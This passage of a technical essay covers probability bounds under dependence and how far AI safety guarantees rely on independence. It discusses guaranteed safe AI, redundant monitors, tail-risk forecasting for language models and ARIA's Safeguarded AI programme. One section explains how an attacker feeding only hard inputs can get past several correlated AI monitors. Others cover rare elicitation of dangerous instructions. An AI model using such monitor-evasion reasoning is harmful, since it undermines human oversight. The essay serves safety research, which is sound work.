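*Large deviations for sums of partly dependent random variables* (Janson, 2002) extends Hoeffding's idea to any pattern of links. If each person has links to at most d others, the population can be divided into d + 1 groups of almost equal size with no links inside any group. The exponent in the Bernstein-type bound is then divided by d + 1. For couples, the exponent falls from 17.8 to 8.9, and the bound on the probability of overload is about 135 in a million, compared with an actual probability of about 12 in a million if partners always make the same choice. For groups of ten, the bound rises to 0.17.

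A larger capacity compensates for this. If each customer may depend on up to 99 others, a capacity of 17,130 calls is enough to keep the chance of exceeding it to at most one in a billion. If the population consisted of groups of 100 who always acted as one, the service would need 16,500, so the inequality gives only slightly more capacity than necessary in that case. Janson warns that it gives far more than necessary when the links are weak, because it does not account for their strength.

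Janson's inequality also applies the penalty for the most connected person to everybody. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) improves on it and gives an example with nine quantities, three that depend on one another and six that are independent. If each range is 1, Janson's inequality in its Hoeffding form multiplies the whole sum of squared ranges by three, giving 3 × 9 = 27. Treating the three dependent quantities as one quantity with a range of 3 gives 3² + 6 = 15. For the service, if one office of 100 people acts together and everyone else is independent, the operator can reserve 100 calls for the office.

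Negatively dependent choices require no more capacity than independent ones, provided the dependence is strong enough. Janson's survey covers choices where one person's "yes" can only make the others less likely to say yes. For example, if a lottery hands out a fixed number of permits across a country, the number that go to one city satisfies the same bounds as if each resident had won independently. Negative correlation between pairs is not enough on its own to guarantee these bounds.

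### Small surprises

Azuma's inequality allows each person to depend on everyone who decided earlier, as long as no single decision changes the forecast very much. Go through the customers one by one and update the expected total after each decision. The first forecast is 10,000 and the last is the total itself, so the forecasting error is the sum of a million updates. Given what was known before it, each update is zero on average. If its possible values always lie within a range of width w, then

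P(S is at least t above its mean) ≤ exp(−2t² / (nw²)).

For independent people w is 1, which gives Hoeffding's inequality again. In a line where neighbours have a correlation λ of 0.5, one person's call also raises the expected number of calls from the next person by 0.5, from the one after by 0.25, and so on. The width w is then 1/(1 − λ) = 2, and the limit on overload is 0.84.

Azuma's inequality, like Hoeffding's, does not account for how rare calls are. Freedman's inequality does, by also using the variance of each update, and so extends Bernstein's approach from independent people to dependent sequences. For the line in which people call with probability 50.5% after a caller and 0.5% after a non-caller, Freedman's inequality lowers the limit from 0.84 to about 0.003.

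When several quantities depend on the same event, dividing them into groups can give a stronger bound than following them in sequence. *Concentration from Product Moments via an Additional Element of Randomness* (2026) analyses a family of examples in which D quantities share one underlying variable. In these examples, the exponent in a Janson-type estimate, which uses groups, is about √D times as large as the exponent in the Azuma-type estimate, which follows the sequence.

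Neither method gives a useful limit when one event can affect everyone. In the example where one day in 1,000 raises each customer's chance of calling from 1% to 5%, learning what kind of day it is can raise the forecast by 40,000 calls in a single update. Azuma's limit is then above 0.999, and in Janson's method every customer is linked to every other.

### A condition the operator can see

If customers act independently once the day's conditions are fixed, an operator who learns those conditions in time can apply Bernstein's inequality separately to each kind of day. Keeping the chance of overload to at most one in a billion then requires capacity for 10,650 calls on an ordinary day and 51,410 on a day when everyone's chance of calling is 5%. A service with fixed capacity needs the larger amount every day, but one that can rent computers at short notice needs it only one day in 1,000.

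The operator does not need to see the condition if its effect has a known ceiling. If the shared chance varies from day to day in some unknown way but never exceeds 1.1%, a capacity of 11,680 is enough, because it is enough even in the worst case of 1.1% every day. This covers average correlations of up to about 0.001, ten times the correlation for which Cantelli's inequality gave a limit of 0.74. The ceiling practically excludes days when everyone calls, which a correlation coefficient alone would allow.

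The conditions must account for everything that customers have in common, including rare shocks.

### Limits that hold for a whole set of distributions

All these results have the same form, which operations researchers call distributionally robust. The operator specifies a set of probability distributions that might be true, called the ambiguity set, and calculates the highest probability of overload under any of them. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) treats Markov's inequality as the worst case over all non-negative quantities with a given mean. Fixing the variance as well leads to Chebyshev-type inequalities.

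The set is hard to choose. If only the mean and variance are fixed, it still includes populations that a month of records would rule out, such as the one whose total is always either 10,660 or 9,985. A second approach is to include every distribution within a certain distance of a reference distribution, usually the past data. A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which for daily totals is the smallest average change, in calls per day, that would turn one distribution into the other. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018) describes the radius of such a set as a budget for moving probability.

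Even a small distance from the reference distribution can make overload much more likely. If the reference assumes independent customers and the allowed distance is one call, the worst distribution increases the totals on already busy days to 10,601 calls. This raises the probability of overload from one in a billion to about 0.33%, or one day in 300. Even with a capacity of 20,000, a one-in-a-billion guarantee would require an allowed distance of about 0.00001 calls. The distribution of T past days typically differs from the true one by about 100/√T calls, so the operator would need records for roughly a hundred trillion days to justify that distance.

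Kuhn and colleagues describe several ways to use data to build a set that contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. These methods assume that the data are independent samples from that distribution. For the service, each day's total is one sample, so the operator no longer has to assume that people are independent of one another, but must assume that days are and that tomorrow's total will follow the same distribution as last year's totals.

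### The price of each assumption

The table shows the capacity that each assumption requires, to the nearest ten calls.

| Assumption | Overload at most one day in 1,000 | Overload at most one day in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (exact calculation) | 10,310 | 10,600 |
| Independent (Bernstein) | 10,370 | 10,650 |
| Each depends on at most one other (Janson) | 10,530 | 10,920 |
| Line with λ = 0.5 (Freedman) | 10,650 | 11,140 |
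| Independent given a shared chance of at most 1.1% (Bernstein) | 11,390 | 11,680 |
| Line with λ = 0.5 (Azuma) | 13,720 | 16,440 |
| Each depends on at most 99 others (Janson) | 13,930 | 17,130 |
| Every group of four independent | 10,740 | 33,290 |
| Every pair uncorrelated (Cantelli) | 13,140 | 1,000,000 |
| Average correlation of 0.0001 (Cantelli) | 41,610 | 1,000,000 |
| None (Markov) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

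An operator does not need independence for the modest guarantee in the middle column if the correlation is low. Assumptions about pairs of people do not help with the guarantee in the right-hand column, because they still allow everyone to call at once more often than once in a billion days. A limit on how many people can influence one another, or on how much a common event can affect them, does help.

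Daily totals can confirm some of these assumptions. With records from a thousand independent days, we can estimate the mean to within about three calls and detect an average correlation of 0.0001 if it comes from everyday fluctuations, but not if it comes from a rare event. Daily totals cannot confirm full independence, or even independence within every group of four people. A million people form about 4 × 10²² such groups.

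Limits on who depends on whom must come mostly from knowing how people are connected. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, argue that it is often much easier to determine whether two pieces of data depend on each other than how strongly. That is plausible for members of a household or readings from one sensor. Determining who depends on whom is harder for a million people with telephones, because the operator has to establish that every pair treated as unconnected really is, and a single news source or AI adviser that they all use would connect every pair.

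A ceiling on the shared chance is easier to state but no easier to confirm from records. An operator would need about eight million years of records without a damaging event to rule out, with 95% confidence, that such events occur more than once in a billion days. An operator who wants that guarantee has to justify the ceiling another way, such as with a mechanism that limits how many people can call.

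## Where do AI safety guarantees rely on independence?

A safety guarantee for an AI system can depend on independence even if nobody states the assumption. Engineers assume independence when they multiply the failure rates of redundant parts, when they infer a failure rate from a series of tests with no failures, and when they treat people's departures from normal behaviour as separate random draws.

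Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, which combines a safety specification, a world model and a verifier, because they considered testing alone inadequate. They point out that evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A proof can cover every possible input, but it holds only relative to the world model. The proposal therefore requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for more than can really happen. A model in which a million customers call independently, each with a chance of exactly 1%, allows for less than can really happen, because it excludes nearly every way customers could act together.

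The proposal ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, and a verifier that produces a sound upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. A verifier at that level would accept the one-in-a-billion figure for the service, since the arithmetic is correct for the model. World models have their own scale, from 0 to 5, and a high score on one scale does not make up for a low score on the other.

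### Multiplying failure rates

If each of two redundant parts fails at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two applications of this rule. A self-driving car could detect objects separately with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and several different AI models could screen another model's inputs for malicious ones.

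Independence is a stated condition of these guarantees, but it is hard to meet. In the earlier beta-factor example, common causes accounted for only 5% of failures but made joint failures about 50 times as frequent as they would be if failures were independent. AI models often share far more than 5% of their errors.

Screening for malicious inputs is harder still, because attackers choose the inputs. In an earlier example, two programs that failed only on the hardest 1% of inputs failed together on one in 10,000 random inputs. If they were monitors, an attacker who sent only hard inputs would get past both one time in 100. An input that gets past both once may do so every time.

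### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 3/n.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. We can be 63% confident of that figure, and 95% confident that the rate is below three in a million miles. Statisticians call this 95% bound the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion tests would take three billion tests without a failure.

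Dalrymple and colleagues note that the result may no longer hold if other drivers change their behaviour. The rule can also fail even when nothing changes, because tests often come in clusters.

For example, suppose 100 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 100 days without a failure. Together they have driven a million miles, but under only 100 days of weather, public events and power supply. A condition that occurs on 3% of days has about a 5% chance of never occurring in that time. If cars fail once per 100 miles on days when it occurs, and never on other days, their overall failure rate is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 per mile, or 300 per million miles, which is 100 times the limit from the rule of three.

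The effective sample size accounts for the difference. If the tests come in k clusters of m tests each, and tests in the same cluster have a correlation of ρc, the limit becomes roughly

p ≤ 3 × (1 + (m − 1)ρc) / (km).

In the example, ρc is about 0.01, so the million miles count as about 10,000 independent ones. A record without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster, so testers have to get ρc from another source. If they know nothing about it, they have to allow for a correlation of 1, and the limit rises to 3/k, as if each day were a single test. Similarly, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during the San Francisco blackout, but together these crossings are one test of how a fleet handles a blackout.

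### Rare behaviour in language models

Language models answer billions of queries a day, but developers typically test them on hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap by getting more information from each test query. They estimate the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time but occasionally comply.

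Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how high these will be in a larger set, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. A test with 1,000 queries can then be used to estimate the score that only one query in 100,000 exceeds.

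In one set of experiments, researchers had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes tested, their forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

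The probability that at least one of n answers is harmful is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Multiplying probabilities is justified here once the queries are fixed, because the computer draws each answer separately. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which is less well justified. They note that data from a trial release can help but cannot capture later changes in use. They consider only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

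Real users copy one another, so a forecast that is accurate when people write their own queries could be useless when they share them. Suppose that one query in a million gets a harmful answer half the time, and the others never do. If a million people each write their own query, the expected number of harmful answers is 0.5. If someone then posts one of these rare queries and 10,000 people try it, the model gives about 5,000 harmful answers.

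*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm for any one query. Researchers steer the model towards harmful answers so that they appear often, then weight each answer to correct for the steering. If the steered model gives an answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in ten million, the answer counts as a millionth of an observation. Researchers can therefore study very rare answers with far fewer samples. Forecasting the harm from a whole deployment still requires knowing which queries will arrive and how many people will send each one.

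### Drivers as random draws

A self-driving car has to predict where the cars around it will go. Many planning methods draw a tube around another car's expected path, wide enough to contain the actual path with probability 1 − δ, and keep the self-driving car outside it. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) examines how small δ can be before the tubes become unreliable.

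If a guarantee covers ten seconds of driving at a time, a δ of 0.001 allows a safety violation about every three hours. Human drivers achieve a δ below one in ten million. Cheng and colleagues argue that autonomous cars need a δ below one in 100 million, or about one violation in 32 years of nonstop driving. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would have one about every four days. Yet the lowest δ they found in earlier work on these methods was 0.001.

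The researchers tested the methods on highD, a set of vehicle paths recorded by drones above German highways, and made the task unrealistically easy. For every test path, the training data contained cars in similar surroundings whose paths matched it to within two feet over the first two seconds. The researchers also gave the models each car's final lane, and a prediction had to hold for only two seconds before the model could revise it.

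The most common method assumes that deviations from the expected path follow a bell curve. The method worked when δ was 1% or more, but was highly inaccurate below that. Combining up to four bell curves, for instance to represent drivers with different goals, did not help at low δ.

Quantile regression sets the edge of the tube directly from the data, so that a share δ of recorded paths lies outside, without assuming a shape for the distribution. This requires enough data to contain the rare paths. Cheng and colleagues found that the smallest δ they could estimate accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend holds, a δ of one in 100 million would require data from trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the problem, because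 a theorem from learning theory implies that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to 1/δ.

Testing a finished car takes far less driving than learning everything other drivers might do. By the rule of three, 300 million ten-second periods without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in 100 million periods. At 100 km/h, that is about 83 million kilometres. But the result would apply only to the software and traffic tested, and only if failures did not cluster.

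Most of the methods that Cheng and colleagues reviewed also treat deviations as independent draws from one distribution. This matters when two drivers can respond to the same thing. Suppose each of two neighbouring cars swerves in one ten-second period out of 10,000. If they swerve independently, both swerve in one period out of 100 million. If half of each car's swerves are responses to debris that makes both drivers swerve, both swerve in one period out of 20,000, or 5,000 times as often.

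Engineers rarely require a single component to have a failure rate as low as one in 100 million, because they can combine several components that fail independently. Cheng and colleagues think independence may be a fair assumption for sensor errors, but not for predictions of human behaviour. If a driver does something that nobody in the training data did, predictors trained on those data will probably all fail to predict it.

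They propose specifying rules that people must follow, called assume-guarantee contracts. One rule might be that a driver who seems to be yielding to a merging car cannot then speed up and hit it, provided others do not mislead that driver either. The autonomous car would have to be safe for every behaviour the contract allows, so correlation between drivers' choices would not matter. The researchers acknowledge that this replaces one challenge with another. If drivers break the contract in one encounter out of a million, the proof alone cannot support a failure rate of one in 100 million encounters.

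### Allowing for anything people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy for people to interpret. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the ways each person might behave without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must show that the system is safe for every combination of these behaviours. Correlation cannot invalidate the proof, because the proof covers the case where everyone does the same thing.

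But a system that guards against every possibility may be of little use. On the highway, Cheng and colleagues found that a tube of five standard deviations, or a δ of roughly one in ten million, extended into the neighbouring lanes, making it difficult for other cars to drive alongside. In the extreme case, every route might lead to a collision, so the robot does not move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

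Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the listed behaviours to be random, so there are intermediate options between a known probability and no probability. The table gives the capacity for each version of the service's world model, calculated with Bernstein's inequality in the first three rows.

| What the model allows each person | Capacity for overload at most one day in a billion | Share of capacity used on an average day |
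|---|---|---|
| A chance of exactly 1% | 10,650 | 94% |
| Any chance up to 1.1% | 11,680 | 86% |
| Any chance up to 5% | 51,410 | 19% |
| Calling or not calling, with no probabilities | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The second and third rows still limit how much people can depend on one another. A capacity of 11,680 is enough if each person's chance of calling stays at or below 1.1% whatever the others have done, but it may not be if a friend's call can raise that chance to 50%. A verifier that checks every combination of individual probabilities still assumes independence if it then multiplies them together.

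How much caution is practical depends on the task. A machine that refuses every login without the correct credentials can prepare for every possible user and still do its job well, but the same caution would make a car in dense traffic much less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect developers to combine strict models of a system's hardware with weaker models of its social surroundings.

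They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This argument is less convincing for rare mass reactions. An AI system could do great harm with plans that work nine times out of ten, but a one-in-a-billion guarantee requires a model that is also accurate about the exceptions.

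### Common shocks limit what a proof can support

In the service example, the probability of overload was an average over ordinary days and shock days. The same is true of any failure F and common shock C. Since no probability exceeds 1,

P(F) ≤ P(C) + P(F given no C).

A proof that assumes ordinary conditions limits the probability of failure only under those conditions. If shocks occur on one day in 1,000, and the proof limits the probability of failure on other days to one in a billion, the bound for any given day is 0.001 + 0.000000001. A better proof under the same assumption could lower only the second number. Without evidence about what happens during a shock, the bound cannot go below the frequency of shocks.

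The system may be much safer than this limit if it survives most shocks, but someone has to show that it does. If shocks occur on one day in 1,000, keeping the daily chance of failure to about one in a billion would require the system to fail in at most about one shock in a million. The alternative is to show that shocks occur on at most about one day in a billion, but records alone can't show this because they would have to cover about eight million years.

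C can also represent any day on which the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version of this argument. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This formula requires ε to bound the probability of error at each step whatever happened earlier. If ε bounds only each step's overall probability of error, the probability of safety is still at least 1 − nε, however the errors are related. Both formulas give about 99.9% for 1,000 steps when ε is one in a million, though justifying such an ε remains difficult. Adding failure probabilities gives a valid upper bound on the chance of any failure under any dependence, but multiplying them to find the chance that all redundant parts fail can underestimate the risk if the failures are correlated.

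To reduce the damage when the world model is wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup system if observations no longer fit the model. If 50,000 people called the service in one day, spread evenly, about 2,080 would call in the first hour, compared with 417 on an ordinary day. The difference is over 80 standard deviations, so a monitor would detect it almost at once. The daily capacity of 10,600 calls would last about five hours, which may be long enough to rent more computers.

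A backup can fail for the same reason as the main system. It can also cause a new problem when many copies use it at once, as happened when Waymo's cars stopped to ask for help during the San Francisco blackout.

### When the AI system sends the signal

An AI system can also cause the common shock by sending the same signal to many people. Suppose it manages the charging of 100,000 electric cars that each draw 7 kilowatts while charging. Before the system is introduced, 5% of the cars are charging at any time, independently of one another. Together they draw 35 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 megawatts, so a local grid that can supply them with 50 megawatts seems to have a very large margin.

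The system then detects that electricity will be cheap at midnight and alerts all the owners. If 60% of them respond, the cars draw 420 megawatts. Nobody copied anyone else, and every owner made a reasonable decision. The earlier records were accurate, but they were collected before the owners received the message.

A small trial could easily miss the problem. With 100 cars, the same message would add about 0.4 megawatts, which the grid would handle. The trial would measure each owner's response correctly, but the danger comes from sending the message to everyone at once.

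A system that searches for the cheapest plan makes this more likely. If its world model treats owners as independent and leaves out their response to the message, telling everyone to charge at midnight will look as safe as spreading the charging over the night, and cheaper, so the search will favour the kind of plan the model gets wrong.

Unlike a blackout, this shock comes from something the developer controls, so a proof can account for it. If owners decide independently after receiving a given message, the verifier can calculate the probability of overload for each message the system might send. The overall probability is at most the highest of these. The calculation still requires a reliable estimate of, or upper bound on, how many people will respond to a message that nobody has sent before.

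### Where ARIA's programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on mathematical guarantees through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original director, David Dalrymple, was also first author on the guaranteed safe AI proposal. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a plan to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within proven limits. Possible applications included balancing electricity grids and forecasting demand, both of which depend on the behaviour of large populations. Suitable applications had to be predictable in principle, with outcomes that were not too sensitive to initial conditions. This seems to rule out populations close to a tipping point. The plan also included worst-case searches wherever the model gave no probabilities, and backup controllers that would perform less well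 but be safe in more situations.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised machine learning. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann, the current director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million, fully committed by that month, has gone to tools that help AI agents and people write formal models and check proofs about them. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still aims to support upper limits on the probability of harm, and models that combine known probabilities with uncertainty that nobody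 can assign a probability to. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Starting with cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty with independence, because a proof that a program handles every possible input correctly does not depend on how likely each input is or whether attackers coordinate. ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claims to "pure cyber" attacks, which exploit the behaviour of code and hardware, and excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the global cost of cyberattacks. It also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in deployment, so a separate team will try to break each verified system in every eight-week cycle of work.

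ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page showed the call as still open in November 2026, and ARIA had not yet announced the next review date or the first successful teams. Several of the programme's theory projects have closed and others are continuing, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. They all aim to develop a mathematical language for models that allow for at least everything that can happen in a given application.

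Ammann still lists electricity supply, transport and epidemics among the possible later applications. People's behaviour affects the outcome in all three, so a world model for any of them will need a justified limit on how many people can act together.

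## Can correlation be kept low by design?

An operator who cannot show that people act independently can sometimes change the system to keep the total within limits. Great Britain tries to do this with electric car chargers. Under the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a new private charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes charging speed. The charger draws a new delay each time, and the owner can cancel it.

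### Random delays

Owners' decisions to charge may be highly correlated because they all see the same low price, but each charger draws its own random delay, so the starting times are independent within the permitted delay. Engineers can check this kind of independence because it comes from the devices, not their owners.

How much a delay lowers the peak depends on how long each charge lasts. In the previous section's example, a message about cheap electricity led 60,000 cars to start charging at midnight, each drawing 7 kilowatts. Suppose each charge takes two hours. If the delays are spread evenly between zero and D hours, the cars charging at any moment are those that started in the last two hours, so

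peak = 420 megawatts × 2/D,

or the full 420 megawatts if D is less than two.

| Longest delay | Peak (megawatts) | Rise in demand after midnight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | All at once |
| 10 minutes | 420 | 42 megawatts a minute |
| 30 minutes | 420 | 14 megawatts a minute |
| 6 hours | 140 | 1.2 megawatts a minute |
| 17 hours | 49 | 0.4 megawatts a minute |

A ten-minute delay doesn't lower this peak, but it makes demand rise gradually, which gives the grid's operators time to respond. The cars need 840 megawatt-hours of energy however long the delay is. The local grid can supply 50 megawatts, so delivering that much takes nearly 17 hours.

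Peaks of this kind already occur. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, fed data from 96 British households into simulations of two local networks. A company scheduled their charging to suit each household's tariff, which was typically cheapest from 11:30 pm to 5:30 am, and a new peak formed at about 1 am. Once more than 30% of homes had an electric car, this peak was higher than the usual evening peak. At its largest, it was 2.4 to 4 times as high, depending on the network.

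The single company that controlled charging in that trial had no information about the load on the network. Central control can work better. In a field experiment reported in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that cheaper off-peak prices created new and larger peaks, while centrally managed charging solved the coordination problem.

Random delays also have to stay switched on. The UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation document, says that some companies read the rules as letting owners turn the delay off permanently, when the government had meant owners to cancel it for one charge at a time. The draft rules would make this explicit and extend random delays to heat pumps and home batteries. The document also recommends that appliances restart at random times after a power cut.

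### Computers that retry together

Random delays work much better for computers, because each request takes so little time. When 10,000 computers lose their connection to a server, they may all retry in the same second. If each instead waits a random time of up to 100 seconds, the server receives about 100 requests a second, with a standard deviation of about 10.

Waiting longer after each failure, which engineers call backoff, does not by itself keep clients' retries uncorrelated. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that clients that fail together and wait equally long will collide again. Amazon therefore adds a random component, called jitter, to the wait. Most of its cloud software development kits now support jitter, according to a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* (2015).

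Computers can also synchronize without any common event. Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, studied routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Each router on Floyd and Jacobson's local network sent an update every 120 seconds, and within hours of a restart they were all sending at the same time. In their model, if a router receives another's update while preparing its own, it processes both before resetting its timer. Two routers whose updates overlap therefore reset their timers together, and may keep sending at the same time from then on.

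A little randomness did not prevent this. Floyd and Jacobson calculated that routers taking 0.3 seconds to process an update needed at least a second of random variation in their timers.

Delay also does little to relieve a lasting overload. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) explains that backoff reduces the work sent by a few clients that each wait for one answer before sending the next request. When a million customers visit independently, backoff only postpones their requests, because new customers arrive without knowing that others are waiting. In the service example, a day with 50,000 calls would leave 39,400 unanswered. The service has spare capacity for about 600 calls on an ordinary day, so it would need about 66 days to catch up.

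Retries can create more work. If a request passes through five layers of software and each layer tries three times, one customer's request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests to a failing database. Amazon limits this by letting a program retry freely until it has used up an allowance, and after that only at a fixed rate.

### Caps and admission limits

A cap on each member's contribution prevents a few members from dominating the total. If a contribution X lies between 0 and b, then X² is at most bX. For independent members, therefore,

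Var(S) ≤ b × (expected total).

If each person makes at most one call, the limit on the service's variance is 10,000, close to the actual 9,900. Halving the cap halves the limit.

In an earlier example, ten automated accounts each made 1,200 calls on half of all days, and the service was overloaded on three days in eight. With a daily cap of 600 calls per account, the expected total would be at most 10,000 calls, even when all ten accounts ran. On such a day, only the ordinary customers' calls would vary, with a standard deviation of 63, so the capacity of 10,600 would be more than nine standard deviations above the expected total. The automated accounts average 600 calls a day, so those that can spread their work evenly could still make all their calls.

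A cap does not prevent correlation. If the limit is one call each, a million people can still all call on the same day. The cap also fails if one customer can open many accounts.

An admission limit directly bounds the number of calls handled. If the service accepts the first 10,600 calls each day and refuses the rest, it never handles more than 10,600, whatever customers do and however they influence one another. The guarantee now depends on a counter working correctly, which engineers can test and may be able to prove, rather than on a statistical claim about a million people. With this limit, the world model without probabilities from the previous section requires capacity for 10,600 calls instead of a million.

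Demand is still uncertain, but the uncertainty now affects how many people the service turns away. If everyone's chance of calling rises from 1% to 5% on one day in 1,000, the service refuses about 0.4% of calls overall. Nearly all of these refusals happen on the high-demand days, when it refuses 79% of callers. An admission limit therefore makes a system safe only if refusing people is safe. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, cars that could not get an answer stopped in the road.

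A controller could keep the load below 50 megawatts by letting at most 7,142 of the electric cars charge at once. Someone would then have to decide which owners wait until the following afternoon.

A limit can also change what people want to do. In the earlier example of a bank run, depositors who could wait had reason to withdraw only if they expected more than about 73% of the others to do so. If the bank stops paying once 25% have withdrawn, those who wait are sure of at least $1,450, compared with $1,100 for withdrawing early, so they no longer have a reason to run. But if more than 25% of depositors turn out to need their money early, some of them will have to wait for it.

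### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use a similar limit, called a circuit breaker, which stops trading when prices move too far. The pause is meant to interrupt the chain in which each sale prompts others, and to give traders time to find out whether there is real news. But it may also create a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt sell early to avoid being unable to sell later, making the halt more likely.

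China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the first limit at 1:12 pm and the second at 1:33 pm, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 am, so the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening.

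The exchanges suspended the breaker from the next day. According to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), the regulator denied that the breaker was the main reason for the fall, but accepted that it had done more harm than good. Analysts blamed its limits, which they said were too low and too close together. Breakers in the United States, Japan and Korea typically have higher limits and have worked better.

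Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect using second-by-second prices of futures on Chinese share indices. As the index fell towards a limit, neither the probability of a further fall nor ordinary volatility rose, but sudden price jumps became significantly more likely. Demand for immediate trades also rose, while the supply of offers to trade did not. Being close to the limit did not have this effect on jumps in a comparison period without a circuit breaker. That period included a fall large enough to have triggered one.

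This supports the magnet effect, though the breaker existed for only four trading days and halted trading on two of them. Studies of other markets disagree about whether the effect exists. In 2015 China did not yet have the breaker, so traders had no halt to trade ahead of. Some still cite Chinese prices from that year as evidence against the effect, because they show no general tendency for a 5% move to continue to 7%.

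The bank's depositors do better by waiting, but shareholders who are too late to sell in a falling market may lose more. The service's admission limit could cause a rush like the one to sell shares, because customers who expect it to stop accepting calls at noon have a reason to call at nine.

### Several models instead of one

Another way to reduce correlation is to have people rely on different AI systems. In an earlier example, 10% of customers followed one AI adviser, which recommended calling on one day in 100. If the customers were instead divided equally among ten advisers that make recommendations independently, the correlation between two customers would fall from 0.01 to an average of 0.001, so the variance of the total would fall to about a tenth.

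Overload nevertheless becomes more frequent, occurring on nearly one day in ten instead of one in 100. When any one adviser recommends calling, the service can expect about 19,000 calls, which is still too many. These peaks are much smaller than the 109,000 calls that a single shared adviser could cause, so diversity helps most if the service can handle a moderate peak.

Real models are not independent either. In the experiments described earlier, mixing models from different families raised the effective number of forecasters only from about 1.4 to 2.2. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how much a better training method could help. In its setting, several firms, such as banks, each use a model to accept or reject applicants. A qualified applicant is shut out only if every model wrongly rejects them.

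If k models each learn from their own independent data, and each has a probability q of misjudging a particular person, the probability that they all misjudge that person is qᵏ. For five models with q = 10%, this is one in 100,000. Cohen and colleagues ask whether models trained on a single dataset can make such shared errors as rare.

They cannot if the mistake comes from something missing in the data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members are qualified for an unusual reason. The probability that a random dataset of m people contains nobody from this group is

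(1 − 0.001)ᵐ ≈ e^(−0.001m).

With 1,000 people, the probability is 37%. When this happens, nothing in the data distinguishes the group, and all the models may reject its members, however many models there are. Reducing the probability to one in a million takes about 13,800 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires the amount of data to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ). They conclude that for hard cases like these, running several models without independent data gives "false security".

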